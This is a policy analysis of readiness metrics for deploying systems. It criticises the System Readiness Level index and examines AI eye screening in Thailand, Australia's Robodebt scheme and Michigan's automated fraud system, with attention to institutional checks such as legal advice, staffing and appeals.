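Here n is the number of technologies, and nᵢ is the number of links that technology i has, including its link to itself. If two technologies have no link, their IRL is 0 and the pair does not count towards nᵢ. An earlier version gave missing links an IRL of 9, but the group found that this raised the scores.

The orbiter makes a simple example. With TRLs of 8 and 9 and an IRL of 5, the normalised values are 0.89, 1 and 0.56. The technology at TRL 8 scores (0.89 + 0.56 × 1) / 2, or 0.72. The one at TRL 9 scores (1 + 0.56 × 0.89) / 2, or 0.75, so the SRL is 0.73. If the connection had been at level 9, the SRL would have been 0.94. Sauser and colleagues matched ranges of the score to the phases of a US defence programme:

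| SRL | Phase |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.39 | Concept refinement |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | Technology development |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | System development and demonstration |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | Production |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | Operations and support |

By this table, the system NASA was flying should still have been in development. The index therefore gives a sensible warning when a system has only two parts and a weak link between them. The table's boundaries are less certain, because the group derived them from trials on sample systems and was still checking them in the field.

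Sauser and colleagues also worked through a larger example, a Navy system with 20 technologies and illustrative ratings, which scored 0.76. One technology had a TRL of 9, but both its links had an IRL of 5, so its own score was 0.58, a full phase behind the system. A manager who looked only at TRLs would have thought that technology was finished. This example is the best argument for the method, but it depends on the scores for individual technologies, and the manager could have learned the same thing from the two IRLs.

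### Kujawski's objection

The sharpest critic of the index was Edouard Kujawski, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, which had funded some of the Stevens research. He began with an example that the developers themselves used. Forbes and colleagues had shown a system of three technologies with TRLs of 9, 6 and 6. The link between technologies 1 and 2 had an IRL of 1, and the link between 2 and 3 had an IRL of 7. The SRL was 0.52. Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, added a link between technologies 1 and 3 with an IRL of 9, and recalculated:

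| Technology | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00 × 1.00 + 0.11 × 0.67 + 1.00 × 0.67) / 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | (0.11 × 1.00 + 1.00 × 0.67 + 0.78 × 0.67) / 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | (1.00 × 1.00 + 0.78 × 0.67 + 1.00 × 0.67) / 3 | 0.73 |
| Whole system | (0.58 + 0.43 + 0.73) / 3 | 0.58 |

The link between technologies 1 and 2 is still at level 1, which means that engineers have only decided what to connect. A reader can't tell this from the system score of 0.58. The new link raised that score from 0.52, although the link that was holding the system back had not improved. Technology 3 now scores 0.73, above its own normalised TRL of 0.67, because it is well connected to a finished technology.

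The formula is also a poor guide to where a manager should spend money. Raising technology 3 from TRL 6 to TRL 7 would add 0.034 to the score, while raising the neglected link from level 1 to level 2 would add only 0.021. The system could therefore reach 0.61, which is in the range for system development, with that link still at level 1.

A single bad link has even less effect in a larger system. Forbes and colleagues tested this on the Navy's mission modules a year before Kujawski's talk. They set one IRL to 1 and all the others to 9, and repeated this for four different links and several versions of the formula. The system still scored between 8.0 and 9.0 on a scale up to 9. When they did the same with a single TRL, the scores ranged from 7.2 to 8.9. The system would probably pass a gate that relied on such a score.

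Kujawski's deeper objection was that TRLs and IRLs are ordinal scales, which rank levels but don't measure the distances between them. *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (Kujawski, 2013) called matrix operations on such data "meaningless".

When an agency averages integration levels, the ranking of systems can depend on arbitrary labels. Suppose system A has two links at level 5, and system B has one at level 2 and one at level 9. A averages 5 and B averages 5.5, so B looks readier. But relabeling the fifth level as 7 and fitting the next three between 7 and 9 would preserve the meaning and order of the levels. A would then average 7 and B would still average 5.5, reversing the ranking even though neither system had changed. If the agency compares only each system's weakest link, A ranks higher under either set of labels.

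Kujawski proposed two ways to report readiness without arithmetic. One is a table that shows how many technologies and how many links are at each level. The other is a pair of numbers, the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL. His example gives (6, 1), with or without the extra link, which he noted "could be a serious problem". He acknowledged that neither method shows how long the remaining work will take or what it will cost, and he wanted a quantitative analysis of the risks to performance, cost and schedule to estimate these.

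### The reply and the repairs

Sauser replied by e-mail before the 2010 talk, and Kujawski put the reply on a slide. Sauser wrote that he could offer counter-arguments, and that the index "has been working well with all of our customers and stakeholders". He offered to put Kujawski in touch with them, but Kujawski says he never received the contact details.

The reply does not address the mathematics, but the users may well have been right that the exercise helped them. To calculate an SRL, a team has to map its system, list every connection and agree on a rating for each. In his 2016 talk, Sauser said that these ratings led to insightful discussions, and that programmes otherwise tend to underestimate integration and overrate their maturity. A team gets these benefits before it calculates the score, so users' satisfaction is good evidence that rating the connections is useful but weak evidence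 for the formula.

Sauser and colleagues, who developed the SRL, had already conceded part of the case in 2009. They compared the SRL to a student's grade point average, which also turns ordinal data into numbers, and for this reason advised against comparing the scores of different systems. They warned that averaging can hide variation in the ratings, and that a manager should not judge a system by the composite score alone. They also wrote that such metrics had outpaced their validation in the field. Kujawski rejected the comparison with grades. He argued that a grade average lets a strong subject make up for a weak one, but that a project with a low score for a critical technology should not go ahead just because its other scores are high.

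The group argued against reporting only the lowest score because that would hide technologies that were ahead of schedule, and a manager might want to move money away from those. This is a fair point about budgeting, but it is weaker at a gate, where the authority has to decide whether the system can safely go on.

Several engineers tried to repair the index. The Navy team gave more weight to technologies that many of the ship's missions depended on, which made the score more sensitive to important parts, but a weighted average can still hide a bad link. McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, listed four properties that such an index should have. They found that tropical algebra met all four, but left to later research whether a working index could use it. One common form of tropical algebra replaces addition with taking the minimum,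 and multiplication with addition. An index of this form would solve only half the problem, because taking a minimum is legitimate with ordinal levels but adding a TRL to an IRL is not.

Ross cited Kujawski and set out to stop a mature part from masking an immature one. His method divides each link's level by the level it should have reached at the project's current stage. It then multiplies the technology's TRL by the average of these ratios and by a similar ratio for manufacturing. A result well below the TRL means that the links or manufacturing have fallen behind. Suppose Kujawski's system is in full development, where Ross expects links to be at level 6, and manufacturing is on schedule. If no ratio can exceed 1, the system scores 4.9 against an average TRL of 7, a gap that a manager would notice.

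The limit on the ratios is essential, but Ross offered it only as a further safeguard. He did not apply it in his laser example, where the cooling and electrical systems score 3.29 and 3.43 although each has a TRL of 3, which breaks his rule that a score should never exceed the TRL. His method also still averages, so a technology with ten links could have one at level 1 and lose less than a tenth of its score. Ross acknowledged that any single number loses information, and noted that the Department of Defense had not formally adopted integration or system readiness across its programmes.

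### A profile with blocking conditions

The simplest remedy is to stop combining the ratings. An agency can report a profile that lists each rating separately with its evidence, and attach blocking conditions to the most important items. A blocking condition is a requirement that, if unmet, stops deployment however well the system scores elsewhere. The Stevens group came close to this in its example of 20 technologies. One technology connected several others, and Sauser and colleagues imagined an engineer who required it to reach 0.80 before work on the rest could continue. It stood at 0.64, so the rest would have to wait regardless of the system's overall score of 0.76.

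Suppose the benefits agency uses its own nine-level scale to rate the model 8, the data connection 8, its legal authority 9 and its capacity to review flagged claims 3. The average of 7 looks respectable, but the profile shows the low score for review capacity. A blocking condition that caseworkers must be able to review every expected flag would prevent full deployment but still allow a pilot on about a third of the claims.

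A weakness should block a system only where strength elsewhere cannot make up for it. Greater accuracy does not give an agency legal power that it lacks. It would not solve the staffing problem either, since a model that caught the same errors and never flagged a sound claim would still send caseworkers 450 claims a month. Other weaknesses can be partly offset, as when a clearer screen makes up for some of the effect of shorter training, and the agency can grade these and use its judgement.

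A long list of blocking conditions would also invite waivers, because almost every project would fail at least one. For each condition that a project fails, the profile should state what work would satisfy it, how long that would take and who is responsible. BP's managers lacked this information when untested valves lowered the rating of their blowout preventer. The agency should set its thresholds before it sees any results, because people who favour a system tend to rate it higher and would have just as much reason to argue that 300 reviews a month is enough.

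## Diabetic eye screening in Thailand: an accurate model in unprepared clinics

In December 2018 Google launched a programme in Thailand that used an AI model to screen people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. Early treatment can usually prevent the blindness. Thailand had about 1,400 eye doctors for 5 million diabetic patients, according to Reuters' *Google launches Thai AI project to screen for diabetic eye disease* (2018). MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that the health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes every year, but that only about 200 doctors specialised in the retina.

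*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how public clinics screened patients before Google's model was introduced. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups, e-mailed the normal-looking photographs to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks, and typically had an answer one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and waited days, or occasionally hours. The whole process could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

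### Accuracy on stored photographs

Google had good evidence that the model worked. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues tested an earlier version on a standard set of retinal photographs. Its area under the curve was 0.991, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026). This means that, given a random photograph with disease serious enough to refer and a random one without, the model scores the first higher 99.1 per cent of the time.

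Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, then tested the model on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme. They compared it with human graders, and a panel of international retina specialists decided the correct grades. The model's false-negative rate, the share of patients with referable disease that it missed, was 23 percentage points lower than the graders', and its false-positive rate was 2 points higher.

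Both tests were retrospective, meaning they used stored photographs. The Thai test included only gradable photographs, those clear enough for a firm diagnosis. It therefore measured the model's accuracy on usable photographs, but could not measure how often a busy nurse would be able to take one.

The model also had a CE mark, a European product approval that covered its use in Thailand. Such approvals focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require evidence that patients would be better off.

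### What the researchers saw in the clinics

Emma Beede, a researcher at Google Health, and her colleagues regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). They watched nurses carry out screenings and interviewed them about the work. Most of what the public knows about the system's problems comes from this study, and its findings are more credible because Google's own staff reported them.

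The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Retinal Physician gives a range of 8 to 39 per cent for the Thai trial, which probably reflects differences between sites. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to give no result for a picture below a set standard. This is sensible because a blur or a dark area can hide signs of disease. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

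The share of patients with a rejected photograph may have been larger than the share of photographs rejected. Suppose a nurse takes one photograph of each eye and the system rejects 20 per cent of photographs. If bad light always spoils both of a patient's photographs, 20 per cent of patients have a rejected photograph. If each photograph fails independently, the figure is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. The true figure would probably lie between the two.

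Nurses also saw benefits. Most could tell whether an eye was diseased but not how severely, and they hoped to learn from the model's results. Several wanted to use those results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. When the system found disease, a nurse could refer the patient immediately instead of waiting weeks for a reply.

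### One patient's visit

The following visit combines problems the researchers recorded, though no single patient necessarily met all of them. A woman with diabetes takes a morning off work and joins the queue at 6 a.m. The nurse hurries through a long list of patients in a poorly lit room, and the photo of the woman's left eye has a dark patch.

The clinic's computer has to upload the pictures to a remote server over a slow internet connection. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning. At that rate, most of the queue is still waiting when the woman's pictures have uploaded.

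The system rejects the dark picture. The nurse thinks the eye looks healthy. She takes another picture in the same light, and the system rejects that one too. Under the study's original rules, a patient with an ungradable picture was automatically referred to an eye specialist, so the nurse tells the woman to visit another clinic on another day. The woman misses more work and pays for the journey, though her eyes may be healthy.

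Nothing in this visit would count as an error in a test limited to gradable photographs. The model worked as its designers intended. The problems were the lighting, the connection, the nurse's workload and the referral rule, and only the referral rule was in a document that a reviewer could have checked from an office.

### Accuracy in the prospective study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study, which tested a system on new patients as they arrived at nine primary care sites in the national programme. The analysis covered 7,651 patients and excluded people previously diagnosed with severe retinopathy. The system gave each result and referral recommendation in real time. As a safety measure, regional retina specialists also read every image. A separate panel of retina specialists set the reference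 standard for judging both the system and the regional specialists.

| Measure, for disease that threatens sight | AI system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients found) | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity (share of other patients cleared) | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Of 1,000 patients with sight-threatening disease, the system would find about 914 and the specialists about 848. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and specificity was almost identical. The model was about as accurate in working clinics as it had been on stored photographs, at least by the usual measures.

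The paper appeared two years after the work by Beede and colleagues, but it did not test a repaired version of the programme. The researchers enrolled patients from December 2018 to March 2020, and Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the system's performance, apparently this one. The good accuracy and the long queues date from the same period, so the results can't show whether later changes solved the problems.

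After seeing how many patients faced unnecessary journeys, the researchers amended the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable pictures together with the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. This fixed the last step of the woman's visit without changing the model. By April 2020 the team was also working with local staff on new procedures, and one idea was to train nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

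In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) pointed out that slow internet, camera faults and the lack of shared electronic records still had no validated solutions. They called the benefits to the health system "implied but unproven". They also noted that the programme's ordinary graders are not retina specialists, so a wider programme that relied on those graders might not match the trial's specificity.

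Yuan and Lee's other concern was whether patients could get specialist care after a positive result. The trial referred 31.5 per cent of its patients, for eye disease, ungradable pictures or poor eyesight. If Thailand met its target of screening 60 per cent of 4.5 million people and referred them at the same rate, its 1,400 eye doctors would receive about 850,000 referrals a year, or roughly 600 each. The old method of screening also produced referrals, so not all of these would be new, but a ministry would want to know the number before expanding screening.

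### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Google now licenses the model to other companies. *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* (Google, 2024) named three partners for India and Thailand, which still had to seek local regulatory approval. The Thai partner is Perceptra, a medical AI company. In February 2025 Google and Perceptra announced a plan to support about 1 million free screenings in Thailand over ten years (Wang, 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*). That averages 100,000 a year, or about 4 per cent of the 2.7 million people the ministry's target implies.

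*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the model had provided more than a million screenings through partners in India, Thailand and Australia. That total doesn't show how many of the patients were Thai. Evidence from routine use is also scarce. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) checked about 1 per cent of the photographs from one deployment and noted that little had been published on the clinical performance of such systems.

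Perceptra has a route into Thai public hospitals through its separate product for reading chest X-rays, which was in use at 611 of them by August 2026 with support from the national health insurer, according to Bangkokbiznews' *เพอเซ็ปทรา เอไอ สัญชาติไทย* (2026). The article, which is promotional, reports that the company spent eight years on the product, found the trust of medical staff hardest to win, and worked through procedures hospital by hospital.

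In November 2026 the ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that includes AI screening for retinal disease, with a target of 4 million people, up from 2 million, according to Sanook's *สธ.-ไบเออร์ ดัน AI คัดกรองโรคจอประสาทตา* (2026). This is a target for AI screening in general, not a count of people screened with Google's model.

More screening helps only if patients reach treatment. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports on a Tanzanian trial with 2,378 participants. Among patients who needed a specialist, 35.9 per cent saw one within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2 per cent after standard screening. This is strong evidence that fast results can improve care, but almost two-thirds of the patients in the AI group who needed a specialist had still not seen one by then.

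### What a check on the clinics would have added

The model missed fewer cases than human graders and had regulatory approval, so the ministry would have had good reason to proceed if it had considered only retrospective accuracy. Of the four combinations of model and institution, this case fits the one in which the model passes but the institution is unready, so a check on the clinics should in theory have changed the decision.

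In practice Google and the ministry had already chosen to proceed within limits, with a supervised study at a small number of sites. A readiness check would probably have led to the same choice. Refusing to start would also have left patients with a service that could take ten weeks. The main gain would have been in preparation, since staff could have found most of the problems before the first patient arrived:

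| Condition | Possible check before opening | Response if the clinic falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Photograph volunteers in the actual room and run the pictures through the model | Darken the room or use another |
| Connection | Time uploads at the busiest hour | Improve the connection or book fewer patients |
| Nurses' time | Time a full session, including repeat pictures | Add staff or shorten the list |
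| Rejected pictures | Confirm who will review them, and how soon | Delay opening until a reviewer is available |
| Referral | Count the specialist appointments available | Limit the number of people screened |

Proposing these checks takes little hindsight. Google's engineers knew that the model would reject poor pictures and that each picture had to be sent over the internet. Testing a camera in each clinic for a day would have revealed a good deal about both problems.

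The rejection rate is harder to classify, because better model evaluation could have caught part of the problem. Researchers could have estimated the rate without visiting a clinic by running the model on all the stored Thai photographs, including the ungradable ones. In an English study of routine data, described by Retinal Physician, researchers ran eight CE-marked systems on 201,438 screening visits. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3 and 61.4 per cent of people with no visible retinopathy. A health service could use those figures to estimate how much work each product would create for its staff.

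A sceptic can fairly say that ordinary field testing found all these problems without a readiness scale. Beede and colleagues used observation and interviews, and their work led to a better referral rule. They also learned things that the author of a checklist might never have thought to ask about, such as nurses editing rejected pictures to try to get a result. A ministry that replaced such fieldwork with a form would know less about its clinics.

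But Google chose to do the fieldwork, and the approval rules did not require it. MIT Technology Review described it as the first study of a deep-learning tool's effects in real clinical settings. A gate could make a field test compulsory and require the ministry to decide in advance what rejection rate or waiting time would halt expansion. Neither step requires a nine-level scale, so the Thai case is better evidence for a mandatory field test than for the scale.

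Under NASA's rule on new environments, the system would have to requalify before the programme expands to clinics where no specialist reads every image. The ministry would need to test it in those clinics with their usual nurses, graders and internet connections.

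## Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system: missing legal authority and missing staff

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS are useful cases, although neither was a modern AI model, because inquiries, audits and courts documented what officials did. The public knows much less about most newer AI projects. Robodebt followed rules that changed only when somebody rewrote them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. MiDAS automatically decided whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently.

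In Thailand, the model was accurate but the clinics were unprepared for it. Robodebt and MiDAS were both inaccurate and poorly supervised, so it is harder to tell what a check on the institution would have added. Testing the software would have revealed some of their faults, but finding the others would have required asking about legal authority, staffing or appeals.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

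Australian welfare payments depend on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients report themselves. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, used the tax office's annual figures from employers to look for people who had reported too little. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, described the method, which the department used from about July 2015 to November 2019. The department spread each person's taxed income evenly over the period and compared the average with the fortnightly reports. If the average was higher, the recipient had to explain the difference. If the recipient didn't explain it sufficiently, the department declared a debt, which it could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

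Suppose a student works full time for 13 of the tax year's 26 fortnights, earning A$1,000 a fortnight and claiming no benefit. For the other 13 she studies, correctly reports no income and receives a benefit. The department divides her A$13,000 by 26 and assumes she earned A$500 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid (500 − 100) × 0.5, or A$200, for each fortnight on the benefit. Over 13 fortnights, the department calculates a debt of A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

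The same calculation would be correct for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight, but many people on benefits work irregularly. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The department had rarely used averaging before. When it did, staff usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Under the new scheme, averaging alone could establish a debt.

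### Warnings before the launch

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law. In November 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation, LSJ reported. Cameron Brown, a former director there, told the Royal Commission that the advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen", according to SBS. Human Services staff had reached the opposite view in June 2014, after misreading a provision that allows averaging only in specific circumstances.

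Human Services' own analysis in 2014 also found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. This doesn't show how large the differences were or how many debts were too high, but it was a clear reason to stop and find out.

Social Services did not share the legal advice in 2014, but in January 2015 it told Human Services in writing that the plan would need a change in the law. The following month Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a brief that repeated this. Human Services staff then prepared the proposal for the Cabinet committee that approves spending. They removed the reference to averaging and wrote that the method of assessing income would not change. The proposal also stated that no legislation was required. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015, as part of a package the government expected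 to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The results of a pilot in mid-2015 were another warning. Human Services contacted about 2,600 recipients, and around 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The department could use averaging when people did not reply, so it would decide a large share of cases by its least reliable method. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but a manager decided not to send it. The Royal Commission could not establish whether Campbell learned the results another way.

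### Removing the human check

Under a 2004 data-matching protocol, staff were supposed to review discrepancies by hand before the department acted on them. Robodebt dropped that review. Some staff still handled cases during the first year, and the online system went live in July 2016. The Royal Commission concluded that removing the human element at the outset was a key factor in the harm.

Some employees noticed the problem early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote directly to Campbell in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns.

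In 2017, after heavy public criticism, the government restored a manual step before the calculation of any averaged debt. The online process worked so badly that the department also had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. Hiring can fix a shortage of reviewers, but neither change made the debts lawful, because only Parliament could have given the department the legal power it lacked. Over the next three financial years, the department used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of the debts it calculated.

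### Who knew and went ahead

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began examining the scheme. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with a false explanation that Human Services had changed the plan to meet their concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April that the scheme complied with the law, and both departments cited that report to defend the scheme for years afterwards.

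Individual appeals did not stop Robodebt either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. Human Services chose not to appeal, and nobody published the ruling, so other recipients could not use it. Carney later told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only 5 in every 10,000 of the unlawful debts. An appeals system that hears so few cases can correct individual mistakes but gives little protection against a faulty rule.

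In 2018 Social Services paid an outside law firm for advice but never had the draft finalised. The Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking legal officer, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015 while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both acts as serious corruption but judged there was too little admissible evidence to refer either person for prosecution.

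The Commission concluded that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, did not engage in corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had been more critical of them. It found that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had changed. The two inquiries answered different questions, since the later one had to decide whether conduct was corrupt under its own Act.

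Hindsight is less of a problem here than in most failures because officials had written warnings about the law before Cabinet made its decision. In 2021 Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021). The Royal Commission later uncovered the warnings among thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen.

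The Cabinet committee's review failed as a check because the people who wanted the project controlled the evidence. A readiness scale with a level for legal authority would have helped little if the same staff had written on the form that no legislation was required.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a more demanding rule, under which each new proposal would state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. It would also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, a central legal office, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. This would make it much harder for officials to hide a legal warning, though ministers could still ignore one. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process.

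### What Robodebt cost

The first two figures below and the settlements come from Beach. The other figures are the Royal Commission's estimates for the financial years 2014–15 to 2021–22.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed | At least A$1.763 billion, from about 433,000 people |
| Money recovered on those debts | About A$751 million, from about 381,000 people |
| Savings in the budget | A$4.772 billion |
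| Savings achieved | A$406 million |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | A$971 million |
| Settlement approved in 2021 | About A$112 million |
| Further settlement approved in 2026 | Up to A$548.5 million |

The scheme lost A$565 million, according to the Royal Commission's figures. The New Daily (2026) put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion after the class actions. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

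### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In October 2013 the system began deciding fraud cases without a caseworker. It also reviewed claims from the previous six years, so some people faced accusations about benefits they had received in 2007.

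The state later acknowledged that it had automatically imposed large fines for fraud without having a human double-check the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. The claimants sued, alleging wrongful seizure of pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process (Michigan Attorney General, 2022).

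The best-known figure about MiDAS is an error rate of 93 per cent, but news reports differ on which cases it covers. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applied it to all of the more than 50,000 potential fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applied it only to findings that no human had reviewed. The narrower reading is more plausible. An error rate of 93 per cent across 50,000 cases would mean about 46,500 false findings. The state had confirmed just over 20,000 at that point and was still reviewing the other cases, but the University of Michigan later put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

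On either reading, the rate is a share of fraud findings, not of all claims. About 93 of every 100 people the system accused without human review had not committed fraud. The figure doesn't show how many real frauds the system missed.

A state audit in 2016 produced a similar number from appeals. Only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure is a weaker guide to the overall error rate. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, which prevented them from appealing in time.

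### The missing reviewers

Critics have linked the failure to job cuts at the agency. The state acknowledged a more specific fault, which was that a review did not take place. Whether the agency had dismissed its reviewers or never planned to use any, it could have been asked at a gate how many findings the system would produce and who would check them.

About 50,000 findings in 23 months is roughly 2,200 a month. If a proper review took two hours and a caseworker could spend 120 hours a month on reviews, each caseworker could complete 60 a month, and the agency would need about 36 reviewers. That would have been a substantial team, but the software had cost $47 million. The agency could also have limited the six-year search of old claims until it had enough people.

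It is less clear who in Michigan foresaw the harm. The agency must have known that nobody would check the automatic findings, since the system worked that way. Audits and lawsuits revealed less about whether senior officials knew before the launch how often the findings would be wrong.

Compensation took years. The state settled a lawsuit by the United Auto Workers union and others in 2017. Grant Bauserman and others had begun a separate class action in 2015, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could receive money for the harm, according to Michigan Public (2022). The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. According to the AI Incident Database, the settlement covers only people whose assets the state seized on or after 9 March 2015, so it excludes many who were falsely accused.

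### Accuracy tests and institutional checks

Both agencies could have tested their software on old cases that caseworkers had already decided. The faults divide as follows:

| Fault | Would an accuracy test have found it? | Check on the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: wrong amounts | Yes, and one did in 2014 | Not needed |
| Robodebt: no legal basis for debts from averages alone | No | Independent legal advice |
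| Robodebt: most people did not reply | No | Pilot with real recipients |
| MiDAS: false fraud findings | Yes | Not needed |
| MiDAS: nobody to review findings | No | Comparison of expected cases with available staff |
| MiDAS: notices that prevented appeals | No | Trial of the notices and the appeal process |

Both systems therefore combined faulty software with an institution that was not ready to use it. An agency that took accuracy seriously would have stopped either one even without a readiness scale, so the two cases are weaker evidence for such a scale than people often assume. They are still strong evidence for testing software before using it to accuse anyone.

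The institutional checks would have mattered more if the software had been better. Even if averaging had given the right amount for nine people in ten, the department would not have known which people those were, and under Carney's ruling an average could not prove any one person's debt. In Michigan, a system that was right about 90 per cent of its fraud findings would still have falsely accused 5,000 people out of 50,000. They would have faced automatic fines, with no reviewer and little chance of appealing in time. An official who saw only the 90 per cent accuracy figure might well have approved either system. As AI models become more accurate, fewer projects will fail as plainly on accuracy as these did, and more of the remaining risk will come from gaps in law, staffing and appeals.

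An accuracy test also depends on what the agency counts as a success. In 2017 Human Services reported that about 80 per cent of the initial letters sent in late 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent the error rate. But the department could raise a debt against someone who never replied, so the 80 per cent probably included many people whose debts nobody had checked. To measure accuracy, the department would have had to compare its debts with correctly calculated ones, as in the 2014 comparison.

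### What Australia now asks of agencies

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which guides federal bodies on technology, has since published a technical standard for government use of AI. *Integrate*, which covers the standard's integration stage, describes it as implementing and testing an AI system within an agency's own environment, including its systems and data. Agencies should test the system thoroughly against its intended purpose before they connect it.

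The Digital Transformation Agency has two statements for this stage. In criterion 110 of the first, *Statement 31*, it asks agencies to check the system and its outside suppliers against their security, privacy and operational requirements, and to identify gaps between their present infrastructure and what the system will need. In criterion 111, it asks them to choose suitable tests for the connection with existing systems and data. In Statement 32, it tells them to manage integration as a continuous practice that does not end at launch.

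Like the Integration Readiness Levels, these criteria deal with technical connections. They list what agencies "should" do but set no score or level that a project must reach. Robodebt's computers exchanged data with the tax office well enough to produce hundreds of thousands of debts, so the scheme could have passed a technical check on that connection even though it was unlawful.

A separate readiness checklist covers more of the institution. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix 1* contains 62 numbered items for taking a project from a proof of concept, a small trial of whether an idea works, to full operation:

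| Stage | Examples of what the checklist asks |
|---|---|
| Before a proof of concept | Have the accountable official and the chief AI officer approved it? Has the agency assessed its impact? |
| After the proof of concept | Did it meet its success criteria? Is there enough funding to go on? |
| Before scaling | Is it clear who owns the system and answers for it? |
| Pilot | Do varied users test it in realistic conditions? Do staff have training and support? |
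| After scaling | Does the agency monitor performance and improve the system? |

Robodebt's sponsors would have struggled to answer some of these questions. In a pilot, 60 per cent of people did not reply, so it would have been hard to argue that the pilot had met its success criteria. But the sponsors could have given good answers to many of the other questions, because the scheme served a clear government priority and had forecast savings, funding and a minister's support.

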